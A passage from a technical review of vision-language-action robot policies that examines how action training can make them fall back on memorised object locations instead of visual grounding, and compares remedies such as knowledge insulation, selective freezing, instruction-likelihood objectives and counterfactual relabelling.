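In early layers, the image tokens carried the layout and the noun carried the object's identity. In deeper layers, the patterns matched the target's location. The action expert reads this location from a narrow band of layers. Patching three neighbouring layers of π0.5's connection moved the path over 70% of the way when the target's location differed, and at most about 2% when only the object and layout differed. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts when its action expert could read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 when it could read all 18.

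The second donor run is independent evidence for the grounding pathway. Both runs use the same image, so copying image tokens between them should have no effect unless those tokens contain information from the instruction. In π0.5, copying them from the middle layers redirected the reach to the other object. Copying had no effect in MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, where image tokens can't receive information from the instruction.

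The instructions are identical in the third donor run, yet copying text tokens from deeper layers redirected the reach, so those tokens must have picked up the target's current location from the picture. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also finds that target positions can be read from instruction tokens in the middle layers. This makes the direct mask's results harder to interpret, because hiding those tokens may remove correct information about the butter along with its remembered place. Reaches increased anyway, so the harmful information must have outweighed the correct information in the scenes Zhang and colleagues tested. An intervention that removed only the remembered place might do better than PSG.

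Swann and colleagues patched only the first moment of each attempt, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions. They did not test cases where an object's old and new locations conflict, so their results show how π0.5 can represent a location but not when a remembered location overrides the current one.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended patching to whole episodes. They recorded π0.5's internal values during one task and inserted them, step by step, while the policy ran in a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. They conclude that the policy runs a motor program tied to coordinates instead of one that uses the objects in view.

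The 99.6% is poor evidence for that conclusion. In the main experiment, the inserted values replaced the action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of the expert, just before the output. By then the network has nearly finished computing the movement, so inserting those values should reproduce the recorded movement even if the policy originally found its target by sight. The test on a real arm has the same problem. After the researchers moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still let go at the recorded position in all 50 attempts, sometimes while holding the wrong block or nothing. This shows that the inserted values contain a specific path, but not how π0.5 chose that path.

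Another of their experiments intervenes earlier. Without an instruction, π0.5 completed 6% of Goal tasks. Inserting the backbone's values from a normal run raised this to 80%. The choice of task therefore comes from the backbone, as the VLA-Trace results also suggest. However, the objects had not moved, so those values could have encoded either locations read from the image or memorized ones.

### How far the diagnosis extends

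π0.5 never trained with masked connections, and its masked behaviour could partly reflect confusion. General damage is a poor explanation for the direct mask, which made the policy more successful after objects moved and left it almost perfect in familiar scenes. The grounding mask did cause some wider harm, with reaches in the original scenes falling from 250 to 213 of 250. A loss of that size would have left about 25 of the 29 reaches to moved objects, and none remained. The direction of both effects is therefore convincing, but the masks don't measure precisely how much each pathway contributes in an unmodified policy.

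Shi and colleagues warn that a failure caused by blocking a connection may not have the same cause as a natural failure in an unfamiliar scene. The instruction-swapping experiment helps address this concern because the action tokens still receive a complete, normal instruction, and the arm goes to that instruction's old location. However, the experiment covers only two tasks.

All the mask experiments that distinguish lost from overridden grounding after an object moves used π0.5 and π0 with one robot arm in the LIBERO simulator. Jiang, Swann, Grant and their respective colleagues also used real robots, but none of them blocked the two pathways while a real object was away from its usual place. Nobody has shown with this kind of test whether grounding is lost or overridden in OpenVLA, SmolVLA or GR00T.

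We also can't tell from comparing π0 and π0.5 what protected π0.5's grounding. Both models started from PaliGemma, but π0.5's robot training used different data as well as a different method, and either could have preserved the link between a name and its object. Separating the effects of data and method requires training the same backbone on the same data and changing only the method.

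## Trials that limit how action training changes the pretrained weights

Freezing a VLM's weights is the simplest way to preserve its pretrained knowledge. But web images and captions contain very little about how to move an arm, so a frozen backbone may be a poor basis for control. VLA developers have faced this dilemma from the start. In 2023, Google's team kept web images and text in RT-2's training mix, so the model continued to train on its original tasks while learning to control a robot. In 2024, OpenVLA's developers found that they also had to fine-tune the image encoder for the policy to control the arm well. Researchers have since looked for ways to train the backbone for movement without losing its pretrained knowledge.

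### Blocking the action expert's gradient

Driess and colleagues compare knowledge insulation with the recipes of three other models from Physical Intelligence.

| Recipe | What teaches the backbone about movement | What produces the movement | Image-and-text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Gradients from the action expert | Action expert | No |
| π0-FAST | Predicting action tokens | The language model, one token at a time | No |
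| π0.5 | Action tokens first, then tokens and a new expert together | Action expert | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation | Predicting action tokens | Action expert | Yes |

With knowledge insulation, all the training happens in one stage. The backbone learns from text and FAST action tokens, while the action expert learns the same movements by flow matching. When the model controls the robot, only the action expert produces movements.

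The block on the expert's gradient sits in the attention layers. An action token compares its query q with the key kⱼ of each backbone token to get a score, and then takes in a weighted mixture of the values vⱼ. Leaving out the attention that action tokens pay to each other, knowledge insulation changes this to

sⱼ = q · sg(kⱼ)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ sg(vⱼ)

where the weights wⱼ come from the scores sⱼ as usual. The stop-gradient, sg, passes a number forward unchanged but gives it a gradient of zero. The expert reads exactly the same features as before, and its errors can change its own weights but not the backbone's.

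The stop-gradient prevents the kind of feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues analysed, in which a random new output layer disturbs pretrained features. But with the stop-gradient alone, the backbone would learn nothing about movement and would be no better for control than a frozen one. Driess and colleagues therefore consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions itself. The action tokens provide a training signal for this that doesn't pass through the expert's random weights. Dividing movements into simple bins also worked, though less well than FAST.

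The action tokens and the expert's input describe the same movement, so during training the model could predict one by copying from the other. An attention mask prevents this by stopping them from attending to each other. HybridVLA, a related design in which the action tokens can attend to the continuous actions, did much worse at putting items in a drawer.

### Following instructions and learning faster

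The main tests used real robots, with ten attempts per task for each policy. In one, the arm had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put the right items in it and close it. The policy trained with knowledge insulation did best. π0 had trouble following the instruction, while π0-FAST followed it well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. On a task of clearing twelve objects from a table, π0-FAST took twice as long as the insulated policy, and π0 again struggled with the instructions. Freezing the backbone and training only the new parts gave poor results on the drawer task and 0% on folding shirts.

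Another comparison supports the idea that an untrained expert does damage. Driess and colleagues trained a policy that generates continuous movements with the backbone's own weights, adding only small layers to carry actions in and out. It followed instructions better than π0, which starts training with far more random weights.

π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on the table task. Each step of knowledge insulation costs about 20% more, so the saving in computation is roughly sixfold. This makes the results on instructions harder to interpret, because after the same number of steps π0 is simply further from finished. Some of what looks like damaged language understanding could be slow learning. π0 did eventually catch up in task performance, but that leaves open whether it also caught up in following instructions.

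On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks in unfamiliar scenes, the average progress scores were 0.55 ± 0.09 for knowledge insulation, 0.49 ± 0.09 for π0 and 0.45 ± 0.09 for π0-FAST. These ranges overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the insulated policy scored 95.6% and π0 scored 95.8%. The near-tie isn't surprising, since a policy can do well on LIBERO by memorising locations.

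Driess and colleagues say that instruction following is "still far from perfect", and suspect that correlations in the training data sometimes lead the model to ignore instructions. The backbone learns to predict action tokens by imitating demonstrations, so if the butter is always in one spot, it can learn to associate "butter" with that spot, even when the action expert's gradient is fully blocked.

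### Separating the stop-gradient from co-training

The full method also co-trains the model on captioning, visual question answering and object localisation. For localisation, Driess and colleagues added images of indoor scenes and household objects labelled with bounding boxes. This is close to PaliGemma's "detect" task, so co-training directly reinforces the backbone's ability to locate objects such as butter. The stop-gradient removes one source of damage to that ability but does not reinforce it.

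The researchers also trained versions without the stop-gradient, the image-and-text data, or both. On the table task, a policy without the stop-gradient still followed instructions well if it was trained with the image-and-text data. Removing the data hurt that policy much more than it hurt the policy with the stop-gradient, which lost only a little. Either method alone therefore seems to protect much of the ability to follow instructions. Co-training on the image-and-text data was particularly important when a mobile robot had to put objects it had never seen in training into a drawer.

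The kitchen drawer test is less clear. When discussing it, the researchers say the policy without the stop-gradient also lacked the image-and-text data, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the stop-gradient.

In an independent test, *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) varied the stop-gradient by itself. The researchers started from the public π0.5 model and trained it on 1,718 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot. People had divided every recording into short labelled steps, such as picking up a plate. The researchers trained four policies, one for each combination of using or omitting the labels and the stop-gradient, and ran each policy 150 times across six tasks.

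| Training | Without stop-gradient | With stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for the whole task only | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Labels for each step as well | 24.7% | 28.0% |

The stop-gradient raised success by 8.7 points in one row and 3.3 in the other. Each difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so this is modest evidence that it helps. The test may understate the benefit, because π0.5's action expert had already been trained and its gradients should do less harm than those of a randomly initialized one.

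Choghari and colleagues found a much larger effect from the labels in a separate test, where the robot had to put a donut in the left, right or middle bin. Without the step labels, the policy succeeded in 8 of 25 attempts, about the rate expected from guessing, and in all 17 failures it put the donut in the wrong bin. With the labels, it succeeded in all 25. Neither policy had the stop-gradient, so better labels alone were enough to make the policy respond to the word naming the bin. The test can't show visual grounding, though, because "left" always means the same side of the table.

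π0-FAST provides another reason to doubt that the stop-gradient is enough. Its backbone learned about movement from action tokens alone, much as an insulated backbone without co-training would, yet its attention did not follow moved objects in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Co-training is an obvious candidate for what protected π0.5, though its different robot data could also be responsible.

### Writing movements as text

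Co-training is expensive, and finding a good ratio of robot data to web data takes trial and error. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the robot data instead, so that learning it requires only small changes to the VLM. Its method, VLM2VLA, describes movements in ordinary text, such as moving forward by 4.2 centimetres. Before any robot training, Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter VLM they used, already assigned such text a much higher probability than the rare tokens that many VLAs use for actions. The researchers then trained the model with LoRA alone.

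Google's Gemini 2.5 model created the training data by dividing existing robot recordings into steps and describing each one. When the robot runs, the VLM first writes a list of subtasks. For each subtask, it writes a rough plan, such as moving down and slightly forward, followed by the distances to move along each axis. A separate copy of Gemini checks whether the subtask is complete or needs another try.

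VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of the original model's score on each of twelve question-answering tests. The largest relative drop was in reading text in images, from 75.0 to 63.9. Hancock and colleagues ran over 800 trials on a real robot arm. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data. The item and its location changed between trials, so the policy could not succeed by going to a place it had learned to associate with the name.

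VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts. Another version used the same VLM, recordings and LoRA training but wrote the digits of each movement as rarely used tokens. It did about as well on most of the question-answering tests but succeeded in only 30% of attempts. LoRA had preserved the knowledge in both versions, but that knowledge had less effect on the arm when the movements were written in unfamiliar tokens. The second version's grounding seems more likely to have been overridden than lost, although nobody has looked inside the network to check.

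VLM2VLA is slow because it generates so much text. One cycle took a median of 6.1 seconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for π0 to generate a chunk of movement. VLM2VLA also controls only the hand's position, not its rotation, which rules out many tasks that need dexterity, and it has been trained for a single type of robot.

On the same question-answering tests, π0.5 scored 10.0 for reading text in photographs and 4.6 for questions about documents. Hancock and colleagues conclude that co-training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its knowledge. But π0.5 is also the model whose attention still followed a named object when the object moved. A policy can apparently become very bad at answering questions and still link the word "butter" to the butter in the picture, so a question-answering score is a poor substitute for a test of grounding.

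### Letting some parts change more than others

LoRA limits the form of a change to the weights. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead limits its size, separately for each part of the backbone. It keeps the image encoders close to their pretrained weights and lets later language layers change more.

Let θ₀ be a layer's pretrained weights and θ̃ its weights after an ordinary training step. Their distance from θ₀ was d before the step and is d̃ after it. The method pulls the weights part of the way back:

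θ_new = θ̃ − λ × [max(0, d̃ − d) / d̃] × (θ̃ − θ₀)

The strength of the pull towards the pretrained weights, λ, falls in equal steps from its highest value in the first visual layer to zero at the end of the language model. If a training step increases a layer's distance from its pretrained weights from 10 to 10.5, the pull returns it to 10 with λ = 1 and to 10.25 with λ = 0.5, while λ = 0 leaves it at 10.5. The pull applies only when the latest gradient indicates that moving back towards the pretrained weights would reduce the loss. The action head has no pretrained weights, so it trains without the pull.

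The table shows average success before and after adding this method. MiniVLA-VQ writes movements as tokens, while the two OFT policies output continuous values. The SimplerEnv tests use new surroundings and objects. For LIBERO, the policies were trained on a separate set of 90 tasks and then tested on the benchmark's usual four parts.

| Policy | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar conditions | LIBERO, unfamiliar tasks |
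|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-VQ | 32.9% → 34.4% | 0.0% → 4.75% |
| MiniVLA-OFT | 8.9% → 35.8% | 4.75% → 7.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8.7% → 17.1% | 5.0% → 5.5% |

The only large gain was for a policy that had been doing very badly, and on LIBERO no policy got above 7%. On a real arm, MAPS raised MiniVLA-OFT's success with changed objects from 22.5% to 52.5% across 40 attempts. But success on the original tasks rose by about as much, from 40% to 72.5%. MAPS seems to have produced a better policy overall, which is useful but isn't specific evidence of better generalisation. The tests changed the objects' colours, shapes and heights but didn't swap a named object with another one, so we can't tell from them whether staying close to the pretrained weights would help the arm find butter in a new place.

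### Why freezing fails in some studies and works in others

Freezing the pretrained weights is the strictest limit, and the results look contradictory. The last three rows of the table give average success on the same four SimplerEnv tasks.

| Policy | Frozen | Still learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-style policy | Whole backbone | Action expert | 0% on folding shirts |
| SmolVLA | Image encoder and language model | Action expert | 52.2% on six simulated laboratory tasks |
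| Policy built on PaliGemma | Image encoder | Language model, small action head | 13.3%, compared with 55.3% unfrozen |
| MiniVLA-OFT | Both image encoders | Language model, small action head | 20.0%, compared with 13.5% unfrozen |
| MiniVLA-OFT | Language model | Image encoders, small action head | 0%, compared with 13.5% unfrozen |

*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several public policies on laboratory tasks with its own policy, which was trained using knowledge insulation. SmolVLA, which normally keeps its VLM frozen, matched π0.5's average success rate of 52.4% but fell short of π0's 63.3%. SmolVLA pressed buttons successfully in 97.5% of attempts but poured liquid successfully in only 0.8%.

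SmolVLA can work with a frozen language model because its action expert is a separate network that can combine the language model's features into ones useful for control. The expert had also learned to do this from earlier robot recordings. MiniVLA-OFT has only a small head that converts the language model's output into movements, so freezing the language model leaves very little of the policy able to learn. The shirt-folding result shows that an action expert isn't always enough. That task needs two arms and precise control of soft material, and features from web training may not contain the necessary detail.

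The results for frozen image encoders conflict more directly. In *VLM4VLA*, freezing the encoder reduced success on SimplerEnv by 21 to 42 percentage points in policies built on three different VLMs, while Huang and colleagues found that freezing generally helped. The frozen policies performed similarly in the two studies, at 13% to 28% in the first and 20% to 31% in the second. The main difference was in the unfrozen policies, which reached 47% or more in the first study. Freezing looks beneficial in the second study because full fine-tuning worked so badly there, reaching only 13.5%.

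MiniVLA has two encoders, and Huang and colleagues got better results from freezing DINOv2, which captures geometry and depth, than from freezing SigLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. Freezing DINOv2 alone gave 33.6% under unfamiliar conditions, close to the 35.8% from their own method.

In a further experiment, *VLM4VLA* first trained Qwen3-VL to predict action tokens from real robot images, then built a policy on it with the image encoder frozen. The policy succeeded in 45.7% of attempts when the encoder was trained in the first step. When only the language model was trained in that step, the policy succeeded in 28.0%, about the same as with no first step (27.6%). A frozen encoder therefore works much better once it has learned something about control. Training the encoder in both steps worked best, with a success rate of 59.4%.

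The paper concludes that the visual part of a VLM, rather than the language part, is the main obstacle to good control. The evidence about the visual part is strong, but to test the language part the researchers froze only the word embeddings, the table that turns words into lists of numbers. Huang and colleagues froze the language layers themselves and got almost no successes. Both parts seem to need either to learn about movement or to have an action expert that can compensate for what they lack.

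### How a frozen backbone can still feed a shortcut

Preserving the backbone perfectly doesn't determine which information the action expert uses from it. The features encode the butter's position, but also the word "butter" and the look of the table, and all of these predict spot A in the butter recordings.

A small linear model shows how the expert can favour the wrong one. Let spot A be +1 and spot B be −1. The frozen backbone supplies two features. One represents the word and has the value 3, and the other represents the butter's visible position and has the value 1 when the butter is at A. The expert computes

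reach = w₁ × (word feature) + w₂ × (position feature)

In every recording, the correct reach is +1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them in proportion to the features and ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The word then contributes 0.9 of the reach and the position 0.1. When the butter moves to B, the backbone locates it correctly and the position feature changes to −1. But the reach is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the arm still goes almost all the way to A.

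The expert relies on the word because its feature has the larger value, which makes it more "available", as research on shortcut learning uses the term. Nobody knows how strong the equivalent features are in a real VLA. But an expert can still rely on such a cue with LoRA, MAPS or knowledge insulation, since none of them changes which cues predict the demonstrated movement.

SmolVLA may be a real case, since it always went back to the old location when Zhang and colleagues swapped objects. If its backbone was frozen, as it usually is, fine-tuning can't have damaged the backbone's ability to locate the object. But as with the frozen π0.5 backbone in Emukpere and colleagues' study, the features may never have contained the location in a usable form.

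### Whether a better VLM makes a better policy

Starting from a pretrained VLM clearly helps. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained from Qwen3-VL with policies trained from random weights. Pretraining raised success rates from 66.6% to 92.4% on LIBERO-Long, from 19.4% to 45.8% on SimplerEnv, and from 20.3% to 49.5% on a set of RoboCasa tasks for a humanoid robot. In *VLM4VLA*, the PaliGemma policy scored 55.3% on SimplerEnv with pretrained weights and 14.5% when trained from random weights.

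A network never trained on web images completes 66.6% of LIBERO's Long tasks, so success on LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy has inherited any visual grounding.

A pretrained VLM's general ability does not reliably predict how well it will control a robot. *VLM4VLA* compared nine VLMs and found that general ability correlated with control performance at 0.84 on Calvin, a simulated benchmark in which the robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row, but at −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO's Long part. These figures are rough because six of the nine VLMs came from the Qwen family, and the paper estimated the general ability of the other three from fewer tests and then lowered those estimates. Kosmos-2, the smallest model and a specialist in grounding, produced the best of the nine policies on SimplerEnv and the worst on Calvin.

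The training recipe may matter more than the choice of VLM. On LIBERO-Long, the nine policies in that study scored between 43.0% and 55.8%, with Qwen3-VL-4B at 44.4%. Lin and colleagues reached 92.4% with the same VLM, also using a single camera image and no joint angles.

Extra training on a relevant skill doesn't reliably improve robot control either. In *VLM4VLA*, training a VLM to point at named locations improved its pointing by about 20%, but the resulting policy completed an average of 3.78 Calvin tasks in a row, compared with 3.86 without the extra training. Six other kinds of extra training also failed to improve control.

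Lin and colleagues had somewhat more success when they trained the VLM on questions about where things are before action training. With LoRA, the success rate rose to 95.6% on LIBERO's Long part and 50.4% on RoboCasa, but fell to 44.8% on SimplerEnv. Updating all the VLM's weights on the same questions gave 90.5% on LIBERO and 45.0% on RoboCasa, both worse than with no extra training. So it matters how much the extra training changes the pretrained weights, even when it teaches grounding.

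Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the VLM on robot recordings before the final task. On RoboCasa, LoRA scored 54.0% and full fine-tuning scored 52.0%. Adding image-and-text data raised full fine-tuning to 53.2% but lowered LoRA to 52.4%, and a smaller LoRA trained on both kinds of data scored lower still. They suggest that the two kinds of data compete for the few weights LoRA can change. Co-training may therefore help most when the backbone's weights are free to change. However, the differences are small and come from one source of robot data.

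The highest success rate, 55.2%, came from first teaching the VLM about object locations and the robot's own viewpoint, then training it on the robot recordings with LoRA. This is encouraging for keeping grounding while teaching control, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the locations it has learned to name, because none of the tests checked whether it follows an object's current location rather than its usual one.

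## Trials that make the action depend on the named object

Other remedies target the shortcut directly instead of protecting the backbone. Some change the training objective or the order in which a policy learns, some add new instructions to existing recordings, and some use a separate model to find the object.

### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, targets the scene shortcut. Suppose an observer sees the table and the robot's movement and tries to guess the instruction. If the policy ignores its instruction, the movement gives the observer no help beyond what the table already suggests. The amount of help is a log-likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule lets us write in two ways:

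log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

v is the image, ℓ is the instruction and a is the movement. On the left, π is the probability of the movement given the instruction, and p is its probability without the instruction. If two instructions are equally common at a table and each leads to a different movement, seeing the movement provides one bit of information about which instruction was given.

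The ratio can't exceed −log p(ℓ | v), which is another form of the information bound from the theory of shortcuts. This limit is zero at a table that only ever had one instruction, so the objective gives no reward on exactly the recordings that make the scene shortcut possible. A policy that uses the instruction shortcut can still get the full reward. If "butter" always sends the arm to A and "milk" always sends it to C, the observer can tell which word the policy received, wherever the butter is.

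Lian and colleagues add 64 learned query tokens to the VLM and pass only their values to the action head. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so what the queries contain depends on their place in the sequence. In the first training branch, the queries come before the instruction and can attend only to the image. In the second, they come after the instruction and can attend to both. Both branches learn to predict the movement, but only the second runs on the robot, so the method adds no delay. An extra loss term trains the VLM to predict the instruction's words better with the first branch's queries than from the image alone.

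That extra term doesn't measure what the formula describes. The first branch's queries depend only on the image, so they can't give an ideal predictor any information about the instruction that the image lacks. In practice, the term mostly trains the VLM to predict the instruction from the image. This could still help by keeping the VLM's language ability in use, much as co-training does.

LangForce succeeded in 66.5% of attempts on SimplerEnv, compared with 55.2% for a policy built on the same framework without LangForce. The gain is solid, based on 480 trials. But the four tasks use different objects, so a policy could still infer the task from the scene without using the instruction.

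### Learning to move before learning from instructions

BayesVLA, by Xu and colleagues, splits the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first is a prior over movements that make sense in the scene, and the second is a likelihood that measures how well each movement fits the instruction. The researchers train the prior without instructions, then train the likelihood.

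A prior learned from narrow recordings would carry the scene shortcut into the final policy. Suppose the prior assigns a 99% probability to reaching for spot A and 1% to reaching for spot B. If the butter is now at B and the likelihood favours reaching there by 18 to 1, multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives relative weights of 0.99 for A and 0.18 for B, so the arm would still go to A about 85% of the time.

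BayesVLA avoids this problem for grasping because its prior comes from AnyGrasp rather than from the task recordings. AnyGrasp is an existing model that proposes grasps on whatever objects are visible, so the butter and the milk both get proposals wherever they stand, regardless of what people usually do at this table. A second network scores each proposal against the instruction, and a motion planner moves the hand. The scoring network could still learn the instruction shortcut, because each proposal includes a position, and preferring proposals near A whenever the instruction mentions butter would fit the training data perfectly.

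In BayesVLA, a separate network generates the rest of the movement once the hand touches the object. In the later APT paper, Xu and colleagues say this split at contact makes BayesVLA hard to scale to varied datasets. APT drops the split but keeps the order of training. In the first stage, half of the action expert's layers learn to predict movements from images, with the VLM frozen. The second stage inserts a new layer after each of the old ones, lets the expert attend to the instruction and trains all its layers.

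Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to less harmful gradients, but their pick-and-place tests suggest that other factors also contribute. The table gives success rates with and without the first stage.

| VLM during training | Action expert pretrained | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns with the expert | No | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
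| Learns with the expert | Yes | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| Shielded from the expert's gradient | No | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Shielded from the expert's gradient | Yes | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |

In the last two rows, the expert can't damage the VLM, yet pretraining the expert still raised success with new containers from 40% to 90%. The expert itself must have become better at using what the VLM provides. Overridden grounding needs this kind of repair, but these tests place objects at random, so the policy never has a usual location to fall back on.

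### A trade-off that rests on a faulty score

Xu and colleagues also compare APT with LangForce and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. They describe a trade-off in which π0.5 copes with swapped objects but not with new requests, LangForce does the reverse, and APT improves on both. The table shows success rates averaged over LIBERO's four parts. Its second row gives Chen and colleagues' results for π0.5 after they corrected the benchmark's code.

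| Policy | Positions swapped | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, in the APT paper | 21% | 1% |
| π0.5, corrected code | 27% | 26% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, VLM frozen | 20% | 18% |
| APT, VLM also trained | 27% | 28% |

The 1% score for π0.5 appears to come from the original LIBERO-PRO results, in which the policy never received the new instruction. LangForce and APT scored well above zero, so they probably did receive it. With the corrected figure, π0.5 does better than LangForce in both columns and about as well as the better version of APT. There is therefore little support for the claim that π0.5 follows new instructions far worse than the other two, or for the argument that blocking gradients can't help with new requests.

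LangForce scored 7% with swapped positions, as one would expect if it strengthened the instruction shortcut. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the method ties actions so closely to language that the policy neglects visual cues. But LangForce and π0.5 use different VLMs and robot data, and either difference could explain the gap. A better test would compare LangForce with the same Qwen3-VL policy trained without the likelihood term.

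### Pretraining without pictures

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) remove the image from part of the training. They first tested how much an ordinary VLA relies on images. They trained one on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then changed the picture while keeping the instruction and the arm's state fixed. With the matching picture, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. With no picture, it did so in 63%. With a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so in 35%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the image could outweigh even a plain direction word.

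Their remedy cuts existing demonstrations into 33,000 short pieces and pairs each with a description of the movement. During pretraining, the policy receives the description and the arm's state but no image, so it can't use the scene. Mixing these pieces with ordinary robot data gave the following success rates, compared with no pretraining.

| Test | No pretraining | Mixed pretraining |
|---|---|---|
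| MetaWorld | 69.7% | 87.5% |
| LIBERO | 92.9% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | 38.3% | 83.3% |

Comparing the method with no pretraining is a weak test of the method, because almost any relevant robot data should help. Lin and colleagues also report that the pieces without images worked better on their own than ordinary pretraining with images, which is stronger evidence.

The paper acknowledges that finding an object still requires vision. A model can safely learn what "left" means without a picture, because left is the same direction whatever is on the table. But if it learns "towards the butter" without a picture, it can only learn the direction in which the butter usually lies. If the descriptions name objects, this pretraining would teach the instruction shortcut directly. The paper's examples mostly refer to "the object" or "the target", which would avoid the problem.

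### Paraphrases and steering

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combine two changes in a method called residual semantic steering (RSS). During training, a VLM rewrites each instruction in several ways, and the policy learns to produce the same movement for all of them. At run time, RSS strengthens the instruction's effect in the same way as counterfactual action guidance (CAG).

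Zhan and colleagues treat success with a blank instruction as a sign of robustness. RSS raised this success rate from 25.2% to 69.7% for π0 and from 50.1% to 70.3% for π0.5. But without an instruction, a robot has no way to determine which task its user wants. On LIBERO, a policy that used only the scene could complete at most all of the Spatial, Object and Long tasks and a tenth of the Goal tasks, an average of 77.5%. The RSS policies come close to that limit, so they have become better at inferring the task from the scene.

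If RSS also uses the blank instruction for its prediction without an instruction, the steering can't explain this gain, because the two predictions would be identical and there would be no difference to enlarge. The gain must then come from the training, perhaps because the policy practised on examples with the instruction removed. In Zhan and colleagues' results, π0's success with the vague request "do something" rose from 26.3% to 64.9%, contrary to their warning that RSS may hesitate when given such requests.

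Rewording tests are more relevant to language understanding. On five kinds of rewording in LIBERO Goal, RSS raised π0's average success rate from 45.1% to 65.5% and π0.5's from 75.6% to 78.7%. But π0.5's success rate stayed at about 30% with or without RSS when the instruction described an object by its use instead of naming it, for instance calling the wine bottle a container for a drink made from grapes.

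### Changed requests and moved objects in one comparison

Zhang and colleagues ran APT and RSS on the same tests as π0.5, so we can look for effects on both shortcuts. The figures below are averages over LIBERO-PRO's Spatial, Object and Goal parts. "Reach" means the same as before.

| Policy | Objects moved: reach | Objects moved: success | Request changed: reach | Request changed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
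| π0.5 | 62.6% | 31.7% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| APT | 54.9% | 18.8% | 50.1% | 30.9% |
| RSS | 78.7% | 46.1% | 58.8% | 37.1% |

APT responded better to changed requests but reached moved objects less often. It looks as if APT has replaced the scene shortcut with the instruction shortcut. However, the version in this comparison uses a frozen two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and its own robot pretraining, so it differs from π0.5 in almost every respect. The drop from 62.6% to 54.9% therefore doesn't show that pretraining the action expert makes a policy worse at finding moved objects. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, also training the VLM raised APT's success with swapped positions on three of LIBERO's four parts.

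A policy can also reach an object without completing the task. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal scene by 20 to 30 cm and left the old places empty, APT reached 67.5% of the moved objects and π0.5 reached 55%. APT completed only 10% of the tasks, compared with 57.5% for π0.5.

RSS started from π0.5, so that comparison is more closely matched, though the two policies were fine-tuned differently on LIBERO. The average gain came from the Object scenes, where RSS raised the reach rate for moved objects from 22.0% to 78.8%. Even in the five tasks where the object wasn't moved to the usual place of another task's target, the rate rose from 14% to 58%. In the Goal scenes it fell from 75.8% to 66.8%. The Spatial scenes make little difference to the comparison because every policy in the table already reaches the moved bowl about 90% of the time there.

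RSS reached eight of the ten moved objects in at least 94% of attempts and never reached the other two, the ketchup and the chocolate pudding. It reached the orange juice in 94% of attempts but put it in the basket in only 2%.

It is hard to say which part of RSS helped, but the gain probably comes mostly from its fine-tuning. When CAG applied the same kind of steering to the released π0.5, the average reach rate for moved objects fell slightly, to 61.1%. Paraphrasing the instructions, however, doesn't break the link between an object and its place, since every paraphrase about the butter still goes with a reach to A. Perhaps varied wording makes it harder for a network to tie a place to the instruction, even though the link remains in the data. Testing this would require repeating the same fine-tuning without the paraphrases.

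Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no training, brought π0.5 to a 76.5% reach rate for moved objects, close to RSS. It helped less with changed requests, where π0.5 reached the right object in 50.4% of attempts.

### Adding instructions to old recordings

If people recorded only one task at a table, the most direct fix for the scene shortcut is to add other tasks at the same table. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without new recordings by adding counterfactual labels, which describe what the robot could have done at a given moment but didn't.

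In the main application, a robot drives through buildings and outdoor areas. A simple program cuts each recorded route into pieces, mainly where the robot turns sharply, and labels each piece with a basic command such as "turn left" or "go forward". A small policy learns to carry out these commands while avoiding obstacles. At the boundaries between pieces, a large VLM takes the image and proposes another instruction that would have made sense there, along with the matching basic command. For example, where the robot turned right into a hallway, the VLM might propose going to the door on the left. The small policy then generates the movement for "turn left", which becomes a new ending for the recording.

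The same image now goes with several instructions, which raises H(instruction | image). If an image had one instruction and gains three equally common alternatives, this entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits. That alone wouldn't force a policy to use the instruction, because the four instructions could all call for the same movement. Glossop and colleagues therefore give each new instruction at an image its own basic command, c, and derive

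I(action; instruction | image) ≥ H(c | image) − H(c | instruction, image)

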